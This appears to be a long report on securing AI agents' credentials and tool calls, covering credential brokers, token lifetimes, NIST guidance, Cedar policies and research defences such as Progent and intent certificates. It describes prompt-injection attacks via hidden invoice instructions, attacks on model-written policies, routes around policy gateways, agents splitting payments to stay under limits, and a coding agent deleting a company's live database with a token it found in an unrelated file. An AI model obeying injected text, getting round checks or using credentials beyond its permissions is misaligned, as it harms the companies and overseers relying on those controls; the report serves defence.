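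Leaked keys are common, though nobody knows exactly how common. According to Kenney and colleagues, GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting secrets, counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023. About 4.6% of the public repositories it scanned contained at least one. These figures are now old, and they depend on what the software recognises as a secret and how it treats duplicates. They also don't show how many of the keys still worked. Because they cover only public code, they can't be used to estimate how many keys sit in agents' histories and logs.

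### A credential broker, step by step

A conventional application often gets its keys from a secrets manager, an encrypted store that gives each secret only to certain programs. This protects the secret in storage, but once a program has the secret, its safety depends on the program using it only as its programmers intended. An agent can't be relied on to do that, because it may run code its model has just written.

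A credential broker is a trusted component that adds credentials to an agent's requests so that the model never receives the credentials. Suppose the invoice agent needs to check with the bank whether a payment has gone through. An administrator first creates a connector, which is a record in the broker containing the bank's address, a key that only permits reading payment records, and instructions for sending the key to the bank. The agent receives only the connector's name, "bank-status".

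1. **The model names the connector.** Its tool call asks for the status of payment 8812 through "bank-status". The call contains no key, so the history and logs can store it safely.
2. **The broker identifies the agent.** It checks the agent's workload identity and confirms that this agent may use the connector.
3. **The broker checks the destination.** It compares the address in the request with the one in the connector. If an injected email had led the model to send the request to an attacker's server, the broker would refuse. The broker also has to check redirects, because a server can answer a request by pointing the caller to a different address.
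4. **The broker adds the key and sends the request.** It does this in its own process, where neither the model nor any code the model has written can read the key.
5. **The broker cleans the response.** It removes cookies, authorization headers and anything that matches a stored secret, then returns the rest to the agent's software, which adds it to the context.

Cleaning is probably the least dependable step. The broker can easily find an exact copy of a key it holds, but it might miss a copy in a different encoding, or a key that the service has just created and put in its reply. Returning only the fields the agent needs is safer. For "bank-status", those might be the payment's number, date and status.

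With such a connector, the developer in the earlier example would have had no reason to paste the key. A broker can eliminate the first two stages of the chain described by Kenney and colleagues, but only if people stop bypassing it. They recommend that companies detect and block anything that looks like a key in chat messages, prompts and logs, and offer the user a connector instead.

### Two experiments on one broker

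Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested a broker their company makes, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. They describe their study as small and not a certification.

They ran test code where an agent's code would run, in a sandbox with access to a single connector. The connector led to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, a service that provides economic data, in the other. They made 16 checks, or probes, and wrote down the secure outcome for each in advance.

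Some probes looked for the key inside the sandbox. The code found no key in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, or in the headers of a request it had prepared. It also tried to reach the addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can get credentials, but got no answer.

Other probes tested where the broker would send the key. The code contacted three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, so the broker had not attached the GitHub key to it. To check that the broker added the key at all, the researchers had the code send GitHub a request without one. The request succeeded and returned the account's identity.

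All 16 probes had the expected outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. It was configured to send the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address. FRED rejected the request and nothing leaked. The researchers scored this separately as a functional failure, since a broker can keep a key safe and still send it in the wrong form. Such failures can weaken security indirectly, because a developer whose connector doesn't work may go back to pasting keys.

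The tests provide good evidence that the sandboxed code couldn't find the key by ordinary means, but much less about what a determined attacker could do. The researchers didn't test redirects, a destination that an attacker had taken over, or the capture of tokens during renewal, and their list of probes doesn't include response cleaning. They think the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt injection benchmark against an agent that uses the broker.

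They also scored eight threats before and after adding the broker. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
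| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Somebody misconfigures a connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgments, and the experiments tested only some of them. The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets seems optimistic unless the company also blocks pasting, because the broker doesn't prevent users from entering a key. The smaller drop for excess permissions, from 20 to 15, is more plausible because if a key can delete records, the agent can still delete them through the broker.

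An assessor at Dana's company could use the eight threats as a checklist and rate them again on NIST's scales. The original scores shouldn't go into the assessment, because the vendor assigned them and they aren't specific to any company.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker puts many secrets in one place, so a single break-in can expose them all. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway, a company that hosts applications, and reached its customers' stored secrets. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, they decrypted the stored settings of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces and searched them for variables named like AI providers' keys. Railway removed the attackers within about a day, but estimates that the stolen keys led to $740,000 of unauthorised use.

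Railway had encrypted those secrets, but the attacker obtained a credential that could decrypt them. The attack began with a credential meant only for tasks such as uploading container images. An internal system accepted it as proof that its holder was a trusted program, which gave the attacker Railway's source code and, eventually, a path to the decryption credential. A strict check there on what each credential was for might have stopped the attack.

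OpenCode Console, a service that manages developers' keys for several AI providers, was attacked four days before Railway was. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that users found charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 affected far larger organisations. Drift, a chat tool sold by Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep sales and support records. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers stole those tokens and used them for at least ten days to export data from hundreds of organisations. The attackers then searched the exported records for more credentials, including cloud access keys and passwords. An agent's conversation history could expose credentials in the same way as the text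 that people had typed into those support records.

A broker is still a better place for keys than prompts and configuration files, which are usually less well protected and harder to monitor. But these cases affect how a company should build one. Dana's company could keep the payment credentials in a separate store with its own encryption key. It could also have the broker request short-lived tokens when it needs them, so that there are fewer long-lived secrets to steal.

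### How long a stolen credential works

If somebody steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, it will keep working for half that lifetime on average, unless somebody revokes it sooner. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year key.

Suppose the company always notices a theft and revokes the credential after a time *D*, where *D* is shorter than *L*. In a share *D*/*L* of thefts, the credential expires first, after *D*/2 on average. In the rest, the thief has the full time *D*. The average is

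(*D*/*L*)(*D*/2) + (1 − *D*/*L*)*D* = *D* − *D*²/(2*L*).

The last column below uses three weeks for *D*, about as long as the METR key was in use.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average use without revocation | Average use with revocation after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one of Dana's payments | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Ordinary access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
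| Key replaced every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 18.5 days |
| Key replaced every year | 1 year | 6 months | 20.4 days |

The loss from a stolen long-lived key depends mainly on how quickly the company notices the theft. Few companies would notice the theft of a one-hour token before it expires, so the loss in that case depends on the token's lifetime.

Malware that captures each token as soon as the server issues it can use it for the full hour, then take the next one. A thief may also steal the refresh token, which usually lasts much longer. For access by programs, the NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends additional controls on refresh tokens, such as registering the devices that may use them and watching for signs of theft.

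Even 30 minutes of stolen access can be expensive. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case from Google's researchers in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly a million dollars. At that average rate, half an hour would cost about $60,000. A short lifetime therefore works best with a spending limit, such as the $40,000 limit on Dana's task.

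### Tokens that need a key

A sender-constrained token works only if whoever presents it can prove they hold the rightful user's cryptographic key. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without that key, even during the hour it is valid.

The first is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth described in IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The authorization server binds the token to the public half of a key pair, and the program proves with each request that it has the private half. For the invoice agent, this involves four steps.

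1. The agent's software creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it includes a short signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. With every payment request, the software sends the token and a new proof. It signs the proof with the private key and includes the time, the address and the type of request.
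4. The payment service checks that the key in the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the proof is recent and meant for this address.

A thief who copies both the token and a proof can't use that proof at a different address or once it is too old. The service can also refuse a proof it has seen before. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it doesn't verify the payee or the amount.

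The second way is mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the program presents one too. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token, and the payment service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

This suits the invoice agent because SPIRE already gives it a certificate, but when SPIRE replaces the certificate, the software also needs a new token. Mutual TLS can also be awkward if a proxy between the agent and the service ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one. DPoP avoids that problem because its proofs travel inside the web request.

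NIST's blog post recommends DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft. This protection can fail if the agent can read the file containing the private key, because an injected instruction could get the agent to send out the key along with the token. The broker or the machine's security chip should therefore hold the key. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent can have it make requests with genuine proofs, without stealing the key or the token.

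Both methods also work only if the service that receives the token supports them. Dana's company can require them for its own payment service, but it can't add them to a supplier's website that accepts only API keys. For such services, the practical options are to use a broker, narrow the key's permissions and replace the key often.

### NIST's guidance on tokens

On September 15, 2026, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their final guidance on protecting tokens as NIST Interagency Report 8587. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for federal agencies and cloud providers. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) notes that NIST wants organisations to apply these protections to AI agents too.

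*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. Access tokens should last no more than an hour. Each must have an audience field, and a service must reject any token without one. Tokens should never appear in logs.

The rule on logs is hard to follow with agents, because developers often log everything an agent sends and receives to understand its behaviour. The company can log a token's identifier instead of the token itself, and an investigator can still connect a request to a particular grant. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires every token to include an identifier and its time of issue. The sample token for Dana's payment has neither, so the company would have to add both.

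Much of the guidance concerns signing keys, which authorization servers use to sign tokens. Stealing a key is far worse than stealing a token, because the thief can create tokens for any user. In one of the attacks that led to the guidance, foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency. The key was for consumer accounts, but because of faulty checks, government systems also accepted its signatures.

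Under the final CISA and NIST guidelines, organisations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and at least once a year in others. The draft based these periods on who shared the key, and set a maximum of 30 days for a key that a cloud provider used for several customers. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version, which followed nearly 250 public comments, is less prescriptive about how to protect keys and more focused on results.

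The guidance mainly covers tokens signed with a public and private key pair, so a plain API key, such as the one the developer pasted, is largely outside its scope. It also excludes the wider risks of giving agents access to systems, for which NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines.

### Inventory, separation and rotation

Organisations that use cryptography have long kept lists of their keys, limited where each one works and replaced them regularly. The same practices, with some changes, apply to an agent's credentials.

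The NIST draft recommends an inventory of keys that records each one's type and purpose, where the organisation uses and stores it, and when it is due for replacement. Kenney and colleagues propose a similar inventory for connectors that also records each connector's owner and permissions. The inventory should also show which agents can use each credential. If a researcher reports a way to take over the invoice agent, the company can then see at once which credentials to replace.

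A list of approved credentials doesn't include copies people have pasted elsewhere, so a company also needs to search prompts, notes, logs and code for secrets and replace any it finds.

**Separation.** The draft also advises organisations to limit each signing key to the smallest reasonable scope, such as one customer, so that a theft affects only that scope. Dana's company could give the invoice agent one credential to read mail and another to create payments, and keep test credentials out of the live system. If a thief stole the mail credential, the company could cancel it without stopping payments.

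Separate credentials also make theft easier to notice. METR had trouble telling the thief's activity from its own researchers' work. A key that only one small project uses has a more predictable pattern of use, and the company can set a low spending limit on it. Global Security Mag quotes Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, recommending a separate key for each project and spending caps set at the provider.

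Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and canceling the old one. In a routine rotation, both keys work for a short time so that no program loses access. After a known leak, the company should cancel the old key immediately, even if this interrupts some work, because a thief could keep using the old key during any overlap.

Rotation is especially useful for agents because it disables every forgotten copy of the key, including those in histories and logs that nobody has searched. A broker also makes rotation easier, because an administrator replaces the key in one connector and doesn't have to change the agent's instructions or code, which contain only the connector's name. The company can then watch for attempts to use the old key, which would come from either a forgotten program or a thief.

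### What a broker does not stop

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credentials problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also had permission to delete the volume.

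Storing the token in a broker instead of a file might have helped, because the agent wouldn't have found it. But if PocketOS had put the same token behind a connector the agent could use, the agent could have made the same request. The broker would have confirmed that the request was going to Railway, added the token and sent it. To prevent the deletion, PocketOS would have needed a token without permission to delete data, or a check that blocked requests to delete live data.

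A broker doesn't stop the invoice with a hidden instruction, and neither do identity checks or delegated tokens. The payment request goes to the company's own payment service, so the broker accepts the destination, adds a valid token and proves possession of the right private key. The fraudster doesn't need to see the token or the key, because the agent uses them on the fraudster's behalf.

In a NIST assessment, a broker therefore makes credential theft less likely, but assessors should not count on it to do much against the misuse of a permitted action. To reduce that risk, the company has to check the contents of each request, including the payee and the amount, as well as its destination. Software in the broker or a separate component could do this, as long as nothing the model writes can change the rules.

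## Policy checks on each tool call

The easiest place to put a rule such as "never pay more than 5,000 euros" is the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the operator's standing instructions. The model will usually follow the rule, but nothing outside the model checks that it does. A persuasive email can also lead the model to break the rule, since the model receives both as text in the same context.

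Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse and three other specialists at Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They consider default deny the most critical pattern, in which software outside the model refuses every tool call that no rule allows.

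In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three defences that only add text to the model's input. One marks off the user's request and tells the model to carry out nothing else, another repeats the user's task after each tool result, and the third tells the model to disregard other commands. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of simulated attacks, 70.3% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and the researchers found all three defences ineffective. The agent used the older GPT-4o. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but these defences still depend on the model complying.

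Stating the rules in the system prompt is still useful, because a model given the payment limit will make fewer requests that the company's software has to refuse.

### How an external check works

An external check has two main parts. The policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. For the invoice agent, the enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the company's payment service. A payment request would go through five steps.

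1. **The gateway intercepts the tool call.** It verifies the agent's token and reads the arguments, such as the supplier and the amount.
2. **It collects the facts.** It looks up the supplier's record in the supplier file itself, since a hijacked agent could supply a false one.
3. **It asks for a decision.** It sends the decision point a description of the request.
4. **The decision point evaluates the request.** It compares the description with the policy, using ordinary program logic. The same request, facts and policy always produce the same answer.
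5. **The gateway enforces the answer.** It forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. If it forwards the call, it must send exactly the arguments that the decision point evaluated.

The description usually covers the subject (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "finance/invoice-agent" },
  "action": { "name": "createPayment" },
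  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "supplier-318" },
  "context": {
    "account": "ACCT-7731",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amountCents": 480000
  }
}
```

AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, standardises this exchange. NIST expects it to help organisations make finer-grained decisions at larger scale. With a common format, Dana's company could replace its decision point without rewriting every gateway.

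The gateway should hold payments while the decision point is down, because otherwise an attacker could get around the policy by crashing the component that evaluates it.

### Attributes and broad permissions

Many companies assign permissions by role. An invoice agent with the role "accounts clerk" gets every permission clerks have, including any that past administrators added for one employee and never removed. According to NIST, broad role-based permissions remain a problem despite years of work on finer controls. Agents make the problem worse because they can try many routes to a goal and may use tools or data that nobody expected them to need. For example, an agent might delete records to resolve an error, using an unnecessary permission that a clerk might have left unused for years.

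Attribute-based access control (ABAC) allows narrower rules. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2019, NIST Special Publication 800-162) defines it as deciding on a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the environment against a policy. For the invoice agent, the attributes could include its name, the supplier's status, the amount and the time of day.

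ABAC can also use information about the attributes themselves, such as who last changed a supplier's account number and when. The company could hold any payment to a supplier whose account number changed in the past two weeks. This gives the real supplier time to report a false change, but it also delays payments after genuine changes.

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard that grew out of NIST research, represents a policy as a graph. The invoice agent might belong to a group called "payment agents" and the supplier to a group called "approved suppliers", with a link that allows the first group to pay the second. Moving a supplier out of its group immediately ends the agent's permission to pay it. NGAC can also change the graph in response to an event. For example, when somebody edits a supplier's bank details, it could move the supplier to a group that the agent can't pay.

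Zero trust calls for a decision on each request, such as whether the agent may connect to the payment service. Checking each tool call extends that decision to whether the agent may make a particular payment.

### A default-deny policy for payments

Suppose Dana's company also pays suppliers in euros and lets the agent make payments of up to 5,000 euros without a clerk, but only to suppliers on file. In their guidance, AWS and SANS name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as systems for running such policies at scale. AWS developed Cedar, so it has an interest in recommending it, but both systems are open source.

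In Cedar, the policy could be:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"finance/invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"createPayment",
  resource is Supplier
)
when {
  resource.onFile &&
  context.account == resource.account &&
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents <= 500000
};
```

The first three lines inside the parentheses limit the rule to one agent, one action and one type of resource. The conditions after "when" require an approved supplier, a matching account number, the right currency and a positive amount of no more than 500,000 cents. "resource.account" comes from the supplier file, and "context.account" comes from the agent's request. A full policy would also apply Dana's own limits, because the agent gets only the authority that she, the agent and the task have in common.

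The policy has no rule against deleting suppliers or setting up direct debits, and needs none, because Cedar refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers. In Rego, Open Policy Agent's language, the policy writer has to include the default refusal explicitly. Without it, a request that matches no rule may produce no answer, and a badly written gateway could treat that as permission.

The policy gives these results:

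| Request | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to the supplier's account on file | Every condition holds | Permit |
| €4,800 to a new account given in an email | The account doesn't match the supplier file | Deny |
| Ten payments of €4,900 to an account on file | Every condition holds each time | Permit all ten, for a total of €49,000 |

The policy blocks payment to the false account from the invoice, whatever wording the hidden instruction used to mislead the model. It also blocks payments to a supplier that really has changed banks, until a clerk confirms the change and updates the file. A fraudster's best option is then to deceive the clerk, and if that works, the policy will permit payments to the false account.

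The ten payments could happen without an attacker. If the gateway refuses a bill for €9,800, an agent trying to finish its task could split it into two payments of €4,900. Error messages can make this more likely. Progent's default message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments". For payments, an instruction to stop and report the refusal to Dana would be safer.

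Cedar doesn't remember earlier requests, so the payment service has to keep the running total and the gateway has to include it in the context. With a daily limit of €40,000, the extra condition is:

```cedar
context.paidTodayCents + context.amountCents <= 4000000
```

The first eight payments come to €39,200 and go through. The ninth would bring the total to €44,100, so Cedar denies it. But if all ten requests arrive at once, Cedar might evaluate each against a total of zero. The payment service must therefore reserve each amount before it handles the next request, and release the reservation if the payment fails. It should also record the invoice number, so that the agent can't pay the same bill twice while staying under the limit.

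Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". To send some requests to a person, the company can define another action, such as "submitForReview". When Cedar denies a payment, the gateway checks with Cedar again to see whether the agent may submit the payment for review. The policy might allow this for a payment to a changed account but not for one in an unknown currency. Open Policy Agent can return "review" directly, because its policies can produce any structured output.

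### Who writes the policy

Administrators know the company's limits, such as how much it can afford to lose in a day. Their rules stay the same from task to task, so the rules have to allow everything the agent might legitimately need. Under the policy above, the agent could pay any supplier on file even when Dana has asked it only to look up an order.

Developers know what each tool and argument does, for example that a tool called "update order" also emails the supplier. But a developer whose agent keeps failing has a reason to loosen the rules, and may not know which payments the finance department considers risky.

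A language model can write a policy for each task. If Dana asks the agent to pay one invoice, the model can restrict the agent to paying that supplier that amount. Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request. However, the model may misunderstand Dana, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

The three approaches work best together. Administrators and developers can set limits that apply to every task, and a model can narrow those limits for each task. Researchers have proposed several designs in which a model does this.

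### Progent

In Progent, each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on its arguments. When the agent makes a tool call, Progent checks the "forbid" rules for that tool first, then the "allow" rules. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Before the agent starts work, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, without having seen any emails or web pages. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

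An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the two policies. It looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Lowering the payment limit from €5,000 to €3,000 is a narrowing. Allowing a €1,000 payment to an account that the old policy excluded is an expansion, even if the new policy also lowers the limit for all other accounts.

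Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, but only 1.0% against one protected by Progent. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

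In these tests, the software automatically approved every proposed expansion, to represent a careless user. The results are therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies, but little evidence of how well the solver protects against attacks. In a separate AgentDojo test, the first policy, with no later updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The researchers assumed that this reviewer was security-conscious and would never allow unrestricted use of a tool for sending money.

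Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to approve. Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update policies, but the researchers don't report how much time these calls add.

Progent supports permanent "generic" policies from administrators, developers and users, which it applies before the task's policy. Dana's company should write its upper limits as "forbid" rules in these generic policies. If a generic policy explicitly allows payments of up to €5,000, Progent allows them without checking the task's policy, even if that policy sets a lower limit. If the generic policy instead forbids payments above €5,000, the task's policy can still set a lower limit.

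### Intent certificates

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a three-stage system that uses a short-lived record, called an intent certificate, to state what the user has asked for. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action, such as reading or creating, and sets limits on the records and effects involved.

1. A gateway creates the certificate from the user's authenticated message alone. It excludes attachments, tool results and the agent's memory. Rules, a language model or both can interpret the message.
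2. The gateway starts with the tools that the company's permanent policy allows, then hides those the certificate doesn't cover.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares its arguments and likely effects with the certificate. It can refuse the call, ask the user to clarify, save a draft, calculate the effects in advance, ask for confirmation or carry out the call.

The certificate can only narrow the permanent policy. If Dana asks the agent to summarise this week's invoices, the gateway hides the payment tool, even though the agent is allowed to use it for other tasks. Hiding tools isn't enough, because an agent that is allowed to create one payment could enter the wrong amount. In a small simulation of seven attack or ambiguous tasks, hiding tools let two harmful actions through, while checking the arguments let none. A prompt-only rule let all seven through, but the researchers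 had programmed the simulated agent to behave adversarially, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often real models disobey.

Zhu and Wang also ran 306 trials with three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model attempted 34 invented tasks three times. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe actions but saved 40 unsafe drafts. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because they take up a reviewer's time and could mislead the reviewer into approving them.

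Usefulness fell severely, with the agents completing none of the 108 harmless tasks directly. They produced 36 drafts for review, and most of the other attempts failed because the model had written an invalid tool call. With the fastest model, 95% of trials took at most about 10 seconds, compared with about 50 seconds for the slowest. The models probably accounted for nearly all of that time. In a local test without a model, the median request took about 0.25 milliseconds with certificates and 0.17 milliseconds without them.

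The main trials can't show how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe actions, because they didn't include a run with the same models and no certificates. The researchers built the certificates on OpenPort, their earlier gateway, which already turns many risky changes into drafts. In a separate test of 176 tasks without a language model, OpenPort alone also carried out no unsafe actions.

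In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent increased an amount and the model-written limits in the certificate were missing or too loose to catch it. The other 16 involved misleading tool descriptions. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the general kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records involved only 18% to 58% of the time. For Dana's request, a model would probably recognise that she wants to pay an invoice, but it might fail to record which invoice or how much.

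According to a reanalysis of the same trials, stricter checking of the certificates' limits would have eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15. The researchers wrote the stricter rules after studying these failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks. A company can avoid some of the difficulty by taking the amount and supplier from a form or an order record instead of having a model extract them from a sentence.

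### A model as judge

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) extends task-based access control (TBAC), which grants permissions for the duration of a task. Older versions of TBAC look up each task in a prepared list. In this design, the agent describes its goal to a second model, the judge, which writes a policy for that goal.

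The company assigns each tool a risk score in advance. The judge combines the scores of the tools it plans to allow, for example by taking the highest, to get the task's risk *R*. It also estimates its own uncertainty *v*, from 0 to 1. Ordinary software then sends the request to a person if

*R* > θ_risk or *v* > θ_uncertainty,

where the two θ values are thresholds set by the company. Otherwise, the software issues a short-lived token with the permissions in the judge's policy.

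In the researchers' example, the thresholds are 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. A request to isolate a compromised database involves a firewall tool with a risk of 9.5, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so the request goes to a security analyst. A request to count new sales leads and post the total in a chat has a risk of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so the software approves it.

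Fleming and colleagues work through these two scenarios but report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks the design would stop or how many tasks it would complete. They expect the judge to add delay and suggest caching its answers to reuse for identical requests.

The design would need some changes to suit the invoice agent well. Because the risk score is set per tool, a €10 payment has the same score as a €5,000 one. The company would have to review every payment or rely on the uncertainty estimate to catch the dangerous ones. That estimate may help with unusual tasks, but a fraudster tries to make a false invoice look routine, and a judge could be confidently wrong about it. AWS and SANS instead recommend sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of any confidence score.

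### Can an attacker manipulate a model-written policy?

An email that can mislead the model running the agent may also mislead the model that writes the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, warning that hostile text in a tool result could cause a policy update that loosens the rules. It adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

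Shi and colleagues reply that the solver identifies every expansion, even if an attacker has completely misled the model. The attacker therefore also needs someone to approve the expansion. This is a strong answer for a company that refuses expansions automatically or reviews them carefully, but it gives no protection to one that approves them all.

The researchers also tested attacks on the policy updates, with the software approving every expansion of the policy. One attack told the model to allow all tools, another told it to permit whatever the attack needed, and a third used AgentVigil, an automated system for developing attacks. Attack success rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but two of the attacks used fixed wording, and skilled attackers have defeated most of the published defences tested against them.

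The solver also accepts harmful narrowings. If the first policy allows payments to any account, a hidden line in an email could lead the model to propose a policy that allows payments only to a fraudster's account. The software would apply this change without human approval because it narrows the policy. An attacker could also cause the model to remove permissions the agent needs, such as permission to pay genuine suppliers. The first policy therefore has to be narrow before the agent reads any outside text.

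Zhu and Wang answer the objection by keeping the permanent policy in force. If an attacker compromises the model that writes certificates, the model may issue one that is much too broad, but the agent still can't exceed the company's permanent limits. They acknowledge that this doesn't confine the agent to what the user asked for. For high-risk actions, they recommend fixed rules and human review, and suggest requiring a model and a set of rules to agree on what the user wants.

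In Fleming and colleagues' design, the agent writes the task description that the judge reads, so a hijacked agent can try to persuade the judge. They recognise this risk and leave defences to future work, suggesting that separate models could write the plan and assess its risk. Two models are probably harder to deceive than one, but the same text might mislead both.

Dana's company can safely let a model suggest narrower limits for a task, as long as the Cedar policy still applies to every payment. An attacker can still choose among the actions that a fixed policy allows. Some attacks, such as getting the agent to give Dana a false summary of what it paid, don't need a forbidden tool call.

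### Paths around the check

A policy engine can evaluate only the requests that reach it. Zhu and Wang state that their guarantees assume complete mediation, but agents often have general-purpose tools that make this assumption false.

| Path around the gateway | What the agent could do | Where to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A general shell, which runs any command | Start a program that sends its own payment request | Remove the shell, or confine it to a sandbox with no credentials and no route to company systems |
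| Unrestricted network access | Contact the bank or the order database directly | Use a firewall that lets the agent's machine reach only the gateway and other necessary services |
| Tools built into the agent's software | Read or change files without a call to an outside tool server | Add a check inside the software, or disable the tools |
| Leftover credentials | Act under another identity with broader permissions | Remove them, and limit what each credential permits |
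| Write access to the supplier file | Replace a supplier's account number, then make a payment that passes the policy | Refuse the agent's changes in the database itself |

The policy engine could check each shell command before it runs, but it would have only the command's text to go on. A rule that blocks a common program for sending web requests wouldn't stop the agent from sending them with a short script. The agent could also write the script to a file in one command and run it in another, and neither command would look like a payment. The operating system and the firewall can block the connection, however the agent tries to make it.

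In Progent's proxy mode, the user redirects the agent's connections to Progent without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that built-in tools can bypass this proxy. Adding Progent to the agent's own software can cover these tools, but it requires access to the code.

NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find abandoned credentials to gain more access. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database similarly used a token from an unrelated file. Besides a sandbox, NIST suggests a hardened harness for local agents, meaning a secured version of the software around the model. For data that an agent could destroy, the AWS and SANS guidance also recommends unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access.

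Dana's company should configure its payment service to accept agent payments only from the gateway, and keep the bank credentials where the agent can't read them. The agent must also not have permission to edit the Cedar policy or the running total. Testers can then try to send a one-cent payment from inside the agent's sandbox without going through the gateway. The company can also compare the bank's list of payments with the gateway's records, since any agent payment that appears only on the bank's list must have bypassed the gateway.

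## Checks that follow where data came from

Suppose the clerks at Dana's company get tired of typing in suppliers' new bank details, so the company lets the invoice agent update the supplier file. An email then arrives, apparently from supplier 318, asking the company to replace account ACCT-7731 with ACCT-9024. The agent makes the change.

The call is well formed, the agent has permission to make it, and the new number has the right format, so a rule that checks only the call allows it. The next payment to ACCT-9024 also passes the Cedar policy, because the supplier file is now wrong.

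To catch this, the company's software needs a record that the number came from an email. It can attach a provenance label to the number, which shows where the data came from and whether that source is trusted, and check the label before it changes the file. This is called information-flow control.

### From secret documents to untrusted data

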